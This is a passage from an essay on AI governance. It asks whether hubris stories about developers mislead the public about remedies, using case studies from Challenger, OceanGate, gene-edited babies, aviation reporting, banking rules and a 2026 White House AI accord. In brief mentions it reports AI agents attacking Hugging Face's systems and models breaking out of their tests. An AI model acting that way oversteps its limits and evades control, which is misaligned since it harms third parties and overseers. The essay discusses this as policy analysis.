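None of these studies used a hubris myth. A suitable experiment would give everyone the same facts about a real event, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and vary the explanation that follows. One group would read that the company's leaders were overconfident, and another would read the same explanation with the story of Icarus. A third group would read that competition had made the company hurry, and a fourth would read that explanation with Alexander's Moloch. A fifth would get only the facts. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of each myth from the effect of the explanation it accompanies.

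Afterwards, everyone would divide 100 points of blame among executives, engineers, investors, rival companies and governments. They would then rate each remedy separately, from dismissing the chief executive to licensing all developers, so that they could support several. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) used a similar approach to study General Motors factory closures in the United States and Canada. They varied the reasons given for the closures, then measured whom people blamed and which policies they preferred.

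Since governments cannot do everything, the researchers could also ask people to choose between packages of rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this in seven countries, with proposals that differed in features such as whether a public authority or the industry would be in charge. If hubris stories mislead people about remedies, those who read about Icarus should be more likely than people given only the facts to choose packages that punish individuals and leave the industry's rules unchanged.

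The experiment would need about 660 people in each group, or 3,300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2015 experiment (61% against 53%). Researchers should also question participants again some weeks later, because a story that changes people's answers for ten minutes may not affect how they vote.

The fifth premise implies that people who read the Icarus story will blame executives more, and support licensing less, than people who read only the facts. If they blame executives more but support licensing just as much, the myth may be unfair to executives without harming policy. If they support licensing more, critics who want stricter rules would have a reason to keep telling the story.

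### Whether the myth flatters developers

Some critics think that hubris stories benefit developers. An article in Prospect about the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations most people cannot understand. On this view, a warning from the industry is partly a boast, since it implies that AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses. A story about someone who stole fire from the gods likewise assumes that he succeeded, even though it portrays the theft as wrong.

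*Prospect* also quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who fears that regulating "a future fantasy" distracts from where power really lies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer some support for this. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of large technology companies or the politics around them. Researchers can apparently neglect structure even without the influence of hubris myths.

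The objection fits some myths better than others. Prometheus is an immortal who teaches people nearly everything they know, so the comparison might flatter a chief executive. Icarus is a less flattering comparison, because he is a boy who made nothing and fell because he ignored advice. An account of misspecification is even less flattering, because it describes people who cannot tell what their own models have learned.

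The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* focuses more on money. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, and 17 days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The article calls the essay a "pitch deck", a presentation for investors, because a company that describes its technology as the most consequential in history is also advertising it. The timing is weak evidence for this, since investors had probably been negotiating for longer than 17 days. The article also accepts that the companies could not stop even if they wanted to, because staff would leave, investors would sue and China would carry on. It therefore presents the warnings as self-serving and the people who give them as trapped.

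A warning can serve the person who gives it and still be true. A roofer profits from telling a customer that the roof leaks, but the customer can look for water. With AI, outsiders have been able to check at least some of what developers say. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the attackers, and outside investigators later examined the agents' records. This evidence does not depend on the claims of people selling AI, although it falls far short of showing that AI will cause human extinction. Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023, also had less commercial interest in their warnings after they left. But *Prospect* is right that people who know how to build AI do not necessarily know how to forecast its effects.

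*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the related claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. It suggests that the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did attract money, that alone would not show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

Flattery could still affect public opinion if it persuades people that only developers understand AI well enough to make decisions about it. The proposed experiment could test this by asking people how competent they think AI executives are and whether they would trust a public regulator to overrule those executives.

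### Whether condemning arrogance can restrain it

In *Which AI myth will we embrace?*, the legal scholar Richard Sherwin expects nearly the opposite of what the critics fear, arguing that a myth's effect depends on the culture that receives it. A culture that welcomes AI as a superintelligent saviour makes the dangers more likely, he argues, but one that objects to "unbridled arrogance" and tells a rival story of social cooperation is more likely to restrain the people building it.

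This could work even if competition is the main cause of the danger, because public disgrace is one of the penalties that could make caution the better choice in the first of the race games. Executives would not have to become humbler, as long as they or their staff cared what other people thought of them.

Sherwin's own proposals focus on institutions. He wants universal monitoring, mandatory international safety standards, and independent commissions to investigate particular models. This makes him a counterexample to the fifth premise if it is read as a rule without exceptions, though a law professor may be more interested in institutions than most people who hear about Icarus.

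His historical evidence is weak. He credits agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons to an awareness that "mutual assured destruction" was mad, but governments may have signed them out of fear or self-interest, without condemning anyone's arrogance. He also describes a culture that objects to arrogance and tells stories about cooperation, so the stories about cooperation might account for the whole effect. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving some people the story of Icarus alone and others the same story followed by an account of how rival states agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

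## Whether blame makes dangerous technology easier to govern

Sherwin's hope that public disapproval can restrain AI developers conflicts with the sixth premise of the argument against hubris stories, which is that remedies aimed at culprits do little to reduce the danger or get in the way of remedies that would. Disasters and scandals involving other technologies provide some evidence, because people looked for culprits after those too, and governments then changed some of the rules.

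### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets after a freezing night. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected. A Thiokol executive then told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its advice.

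The presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, brought out these details in public hearings by trying to establish who had decided to launch. It criticised managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for not telling the officials in charge of the launch about the engineers' doubts.

The commission also found heat damage to the O-rings on three of the twenty earlier flights launched at 66°F or above, and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. But the engineers and managers who argued that evening had mainly compared the damaged flights with one another, and some of those had been warm. They had the evidence to settle the argument but did not set it out so that the pattern showed.

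The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules to stay on schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she concluded that they had largely followed the rules. She called the failure the "normalization of deviance". When the O-rings were first damaged, engineers studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable. The next flights came back safely, so somewhat worse damage also came to seem acceptable. Thiokol's engineers had taken part in these judgements for years before they objected to the launch.

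Vaughan's account fits those years better than the evening before the launch, when the managers heard an explicit warning and demanded proof that launching would be unsafe. Someone could accept everything she says about the earlier flights and still think the managers acted recklessly that night.

After the accident NASA redesigned the joint under outside supervision and set up a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. Shuttles flew again in 1988. In 2003 Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigation, which Vaughan assisted, concluded that NASA had never corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The managers at the centre of the 1986 decision had left long before Columbia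 was lost, so the case is about as close to a replacement test as history provides, and it supports Vaughan's view.

### OceanGate

Stockton Rush is a better candidate for a hubris story. He ran OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with an experimental carbon-fibre hull. He was piloting it on 18 June 2023 when it imploded, killing him and the four others on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that his negligence contributed to the other four deaths. If he had survived, the board would have recommended that prosecutors consider a criminal investigation under a law that covers both ships' masters and company executives.

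Much of the evidence is about Rush's conduct. To save time, he had the Titan's 3,500-pound front dome attached with four bolts instead of eighteen, and during a lift in 2021 the bolts sheared and the dome fell off. He made the submersible seem better tested than it was by counting 49 dives by an earlier hull that OceanGate had scrapped. The new hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to a wreck at 3,840 metres. An employee recalled Rush saying that he could "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

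In the terms used earlier for AI executives, Rush seems to have been overconfident, since he trusted the Titan with his own life and lent the company large sums. He also showed contempt for limits when, to get a captain's licence, he submitted a letter that gave the Titan's size as 26 tons. Investigators later estimated it at 4 tons.

Other operators worked under the same weak rules, and the U.S. Coast Guard credits established practices with giving commercial submersibles a strong safety record. Any explanation of why the Titan imploded when other submersibles did not must therefore include Rush, but the rules are needed to explain why someone like him could carry passengers for three seasons in an uncertified submersible.

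The rules for submersibles had plenty of gaps. OceanGate exploited a category meant for research ships and called its passengers "mission specialists". The main international safety treaty covers ships with more than twelve passengers, while the guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary. The Coast Guard lacked inspectors who understood submersibles. It also limited the passenger submersibles it inspected to a depth of 150 feet, which may have encouraged companies that wanted to go deeper to avoid inspection. The board concluded that the lack of effective regulation "likely contributed" to Rush's decision to work outside the rules.

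The Coast Guard's investigation also found that no misconduct, incompetence or negligence by its own staff had contributed to the accident. That may be right, but the Coast Guard had failed to regulate the company effectively, so it had an obvious interest in blaming a reckless chief executive.

Blame also did damage inside OceanGate before the accident, because the company punished people whose warnings it needed. In 2018 Rush fired his director of operations shortly after the man raised safety concerns in an inspection. In 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve an expedition because of data from the first hull, which turned out to have a large crack. He reported that Rush then told him that two board members thought somebody had to take responsibility for the hull, that it would not be Rush, and that he would be fired. By the 2023 expedition OceanGate had no director of engineering,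 although an earlier one had persuaded Rush to stop diving and run more tests.

The fired director of operations complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American whistleblowers. OSHA did not investigate in time or coordinate properly with the Coast Guard, and the board calls this a missed opportunity. Financial pressure added to the danger. In 2023 OceanGate asked employees to go without pay for a time. It had left the Titan outdoors for most of a Canadian winter, and it hired a cheaper support ship that made inspections at sea nearly impossible. The pressure came from investors and from customers who had paid in advance, which shows that a company can compromise on safety even when it isn't racing competitors.

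The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, by contrast, states that it is not the board's function to assign fault or liability. The board's summary, *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026), opens by noting that accidents rarely have a single cause. Its press release, *Titan submersible operated without oversight* (2026), announced six recommendations.

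An inquiry can evidently show how much one person mattered without deciding how much blame he deserves. The Canadian board described Rush as involved in everything from finance and staffing to the design of the hull, according to The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion*. It also criticised Canada's own maritime regulator, Transport Canada. The board's chair, Yoan Marier, said that several government bodies had important information about the Titan but that "no one was responsible for connecting the dots", as The Daily Wire's *Final Titan report reveals what caused deadly submersible implosion* reports.

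The reforms so far do not depend on future chief executives being humble. OSHA now sends complaints from maritime whistleblowers to an inbox that Coast Guard staff monitor full-time. The American board also recommended that nearly every submersible carrying anyone other than its owner should meet the standards of a recognised certifying body. When the board's report came out in August 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard said its Commandant still had to review the recommendations. The board blamed Rush and still proposed rules for everyone, although the rules could have come years earlier if officials had paid attention to his employees.

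### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Two months later, officials in Guangdong province reported that he had sought personal fame and profit, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics review. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and gave two collaborators shorter sentences. Newspapers and scientists around the world called him a rogue.

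The charge revealed a real deception. But in *The untold story of the "circle of trust"* (2019), the journalist Jon Cohen reported in *Science* that some scientists and advisers, including some in the United States, had known about the plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. Stanford University reviewed what its staff had known and concluded that they had not taken part and had told He of their concerns. People could therefore disapprove of the experiment and still do nothing effective to stop it, partly because there was no obvious authority to alert.

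J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science who interviewed He Jiankui at length, goes further, arguing that the story of a rogue scientist protects a culture that rewards people for being first. In his view, He had learned from that culture to expect admiration once the shock wore off. The rogue story suited Chinese officials and foreign scientists because it implied that their institutions were sound and one man had deceived them. Hurlbut relies a good deal on He's own account, and a man accused of acting alone has reason to stress how much encouragement he received, but that motive doesn't account for the number of people who knew what he was doing.

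In 2021 China made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with a sentence of up to seven years. The law applies to everybody, so here too a story about one culprit did not prevent a general rule. But it punishes the person who carries out the procedure and gives colleagues who hear about a plan no particular reason to report it. A World Health Organization committee came closer to addressing the critics' concern that year by recommending a confidential way to report unethical or unregistered work.

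### Why aviation protects people who report mistakes

Pilots have had such a system for half a century. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early because its crew had misunderstood an instruction. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

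The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

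Suppose five crews narrowly escape the same danger before a sixth crashes. If each crew has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report before the crash is only about 23%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 97%. By discouraging reports, a regulator that punishes every confession may therefore learn of fewer dangers than one that punishes none, even though it looks stricter.

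Denmark provides some evidence that fear of punishment was keeping people from reporting mistakes. After a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their own, reports rose from about fifteen a year to more than nine hundred. The increase reflects greater openness about mistakes, but it cannot by itself show that flying became safer. Accident rates have fallen a long way since the 1970s, but better engines, training and warning systems also contributed, and there is no comparable aviation industry without confidential reporting to use as a comparison.

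AI developers are in some ways where the airlines were in 1974. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their tests, an early confidential report from one company could have warned the other. But an AI company that reports a mistake might give away a trade secret, which a pilot's report usually does not. So a reporting system for AI would have to protect companies from their competitors as well as staff from their employers.

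Confidential reporting would also do little about someone like Rush, who already knew what his employees were worried about. OceanGate's safety manual encouraged people to raise concerns, but the company fired some of those who did. Confidential reporting mainly helps when executives don't know about a danger. If an executive knows and carries on, the report has to go to somebody who can overrule him.

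### Making one manager answerable

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers to account because responsibility had been spread across committees. In 2013, a parliamentary commission recommended that banks assign each important responsibility to a named person. The resulting Senior Managers Regime began in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, regulators can punish the manager, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

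This blame is unusual because it is announced in advance and attaches to a position, so the next person to take the job also takes on the responsibility. It can therefore change the incentives of everyone who might hold the job, whether arrogant or modest, and a critic of hubris stories need not object to it.

In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank. They used personal blame to protect a whistleblower, the reverse of what happened at OceanGate. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system. The move locked customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million, so the regulators did not let the company shift all the blame onto him.

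The evidence that the regime works is weak. In an evaluation published in 2020 by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and they may have been describing better paperwork rather than better behaviour. The evaluation also had no comparison group. Regulators have completed few cases against individuals, which might mean that managers are taking more care or that the cases are hard to prove.

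For AI, a similar rule could require a developer to name the person who decides whether to stop a dangerous test. After the Hugging Face incident, a regulator could then have asked what steps OpenAI's leaders had taken to understand the agents' messages. But personal penalties might make executives avoid learning about problems. Banking regulators deal with this by punishing managers who failed to find out what they reasonably should have known and treating honest disclosure more leniently.

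### Liability and shared responsibility

None of this helps much when the harm comes from many people who each followed the rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young illustrates what she calls structural injustice with the example of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and cannot find another she can afford within reach of her job. Her landlord, the developers and the other tenants all act legally and more or less decently, but together they put her at risk of homelessness.

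Young distinguished two kinds of responsibility. Under what she called the liability model, an investigator looks back at a harm, finds the person whose actions caused it and assigns blame or damages, which usually absolves everyone else. Young thought this model suited a crime or a negligent accident but was a poor fit for Sandy's situation. Under her social connection model, everybody who contributes to a harmful structure through ordinary activities shares responsibility for changing it. They are not guilty, but they are obliged to work with others because none of them can change the structure alone.

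Young thinks how much each person should do depends on four things: their power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act together. If we apply this to the AI race, chief executives and presidents have the most power. Shareholders benefit but individually have little influence. The public has a strong interest in change. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* used their ability to act together. Young was writing about injustice rather than catastrophic risk, but the problems have a similar structure. One difference is that an AI disaster might leave nobody to assign liability afterward.

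Young's distinction bears on the fourth premise of the argument against hubris stories. She largely agrees that people do not deserve the main blame for what they could not have changed, but she holds that they are still responsible. An executive who cannot slow down alone should be organising others to slow down together.

In her foreword to Iris Marion Young's book, Martha Nussbaum questioned why people who fail in an obligation to work for change should escape blame a few years later. Young had hoped to avoid blaming people because it makes them defensive and sets them arguing over who did what. Nussbaum's point seems right for powerful people. The executives who called for regulation in September 2026 could fairly face criticism later if they lobby against it, even if none of them could have ended the race alone.

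### Shame as a cost of racing

Blame might also help by changing behaviour before anything goes wrong. Stigma, the social penalty for doing something others consider shameful, can in principle solve a collective action problem. In the prisoner's dilemma from the race models, racing yields 4 and caution 3 if the rival is cautious, while racing yields 2 and caution 1 if the rival races. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so a stigma that lowers its payoff by more than 1 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does.

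If both developers would feel that much shame about racing, neither races, so neither feels it. But the result depends on who would feel the shame and when. The table shows what happens if the shame penalty is 1.5.

| Who feels shame about racing | What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Both developers | Both are cautious | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | A is cautious, B races | 1 | 4 |
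| Both, but only if the other is cautious | Both are cautious, or both race | 3 or 2 | 3 or 2 |

If only one of two developers feels shame, the other does better than it would with no stigma. This may be dangerous as well as unfair. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the chance of disaster depends on the winner's precautions, so a stigma that holds back only the more careful developers could let the least careful one win.

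The last row is probably the most realistic. People feel less ashamed of doing what everyone else is doing, and "my rivals are racing" is already the standard excuse. If shame disappears when the other side races, the payoffs become those of a stag hunt. Stigma can then protect an existing agreement to be cautious but cannot end a race that has begun.

A weaker stigma would still be useful in the stag hunt. In the earlier example, a developer would choose caution only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would too. If shame reduced the payoff from racing by 0.5, whatever the rival did, that threshold would fall to one third.

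A rival who feels no shame may still depend on people who would be ashamed to support reckless development. Amodei's account of how he recruits staff suggests that engineers care whether their employer behaves responsibly, and a company that cannot hire them will fall behind. Customers, investors and chip suppliers could also hurt a company they disapprove of by refusing to deal with it. Such pressure is less likely to work on a rival in another country, particularly if its government presents racing as a patriotic duty and its engineers are proud to take part.

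### The nuclear taboo

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a successful stigma. No country has used one in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why. The United States had a huge nuclear advantage during the Korean War, and neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. She traced a growing sense among American officials that using the bomb was unthinkable for a civilised country. Some officials resented the taboo at first, including John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted to break it because it deprived the United States of a useful weapon.

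Tannenwald credits peace campaigners and non-nuclear countries with much of the nuclear taboo's strength, so their disapproval seems to have restrained governments that had nuclear weapons. It affected even governments whose leaders did not share it, because they had to consider what allies and voters would think.

Opinion surveys suggest that the taboo may be weaker than she thought. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a ground invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. About 60% approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city instead, even when it would kill two million civilians. In the game, this means the penalty of shame was too small once the stakes had risen. If superintelligence offers a decisive advantage, as some developers believe, the stigma would have to be very strong to deter them.

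Another problem with the comparison is that the taboo is against using nuclear weapons, while the AI race is about building a technology. The stigma on use did not prevent the nuclear arms race, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Cusimano Love's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026) notes that Leo XIV compared "disarming" AI to nuclear disarmament, but stigma has done less to bring about disarmament than to prevent use.

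Training a more powerful model, unlike a nuclear explosion, can also be hidden and is hard to recognise. A useful stigma for AI would need a clearly defined offence, such as using a new model to improve its successor before an agreed waiting period is over, and some way to tell when a developer had committed it.

Biological weapons show what can happen when disapproval is not backed by inspection. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and most countries came to regard such weapons as repugnant. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The stigma affected what Soviet leaders admitted far more than what they did. He Jiankui likewise concealed an experiment that he knew many people would condemn. Disapproval without inspection may drive dangerous work out of sight, which in Fudenberg and Koh's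 model makes restraint harder to sustain. Blame also has a political drawback, since people who come to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong are less willing to compromise on it.

### Whom the AI rules bind

Governments can aim AI rules at companies, at the people who run them or at the race between companies. The European Union's AI Act aims at companies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

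A fine of this kind works like the shame cost in the game, except that it also affects developers who feel no shame. It applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, so it can reach several rivals at once. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion. A company might willingly pay that for a few months' lead in a market it expects to be worth trillions. Shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who made the decision may pay nothing.

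Illinois has turned to audits of developers. An audit can find a weakness before anyone gets hurt, whereas a fine usually follows a violation. Audits also work in much the same way whether the weakness is due to pride, haste or ignorance. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan may not notice that the plan is bad. This is Jasanoff's worry about methods that measure only what experts have chosen to measure.

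The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the weakest of these measures. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang signed it alongside Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

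The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

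Three of these four layers are inside the company, and OceanGate had rough equivalents of all three. It had a safety manual with a system for cancelling dives, a mission director who could stop them, and a board of directors that included a retired admiral. Investigators found no case in which the system had cancelled a dive. Rush overruled the mission director, and the board mostly listened to his plans. OceanGate lacked an outside inspector whom Rush could not dismiss. The accord provides for an outside auditor, but its four commitments don't stop a company from replacing an auditor it finds troublesome.

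The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A structuralist would object that this treats the danger as the sum of separate companies' mistakes. The accord contains no commitment to slow down if others do, and it binds nobody outside the six companies. It says the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. If those meetings produced a shared limit on how fast the companies develop AI, the accord would begin to address the race between them.

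For now, the accord's only penalty is shame. The signatures help because reporters know whom to ask if a company breaks its word. But the auditors report to the company's own board and do not have to make their findings public, so outsiders may never learn that the company broke its word.
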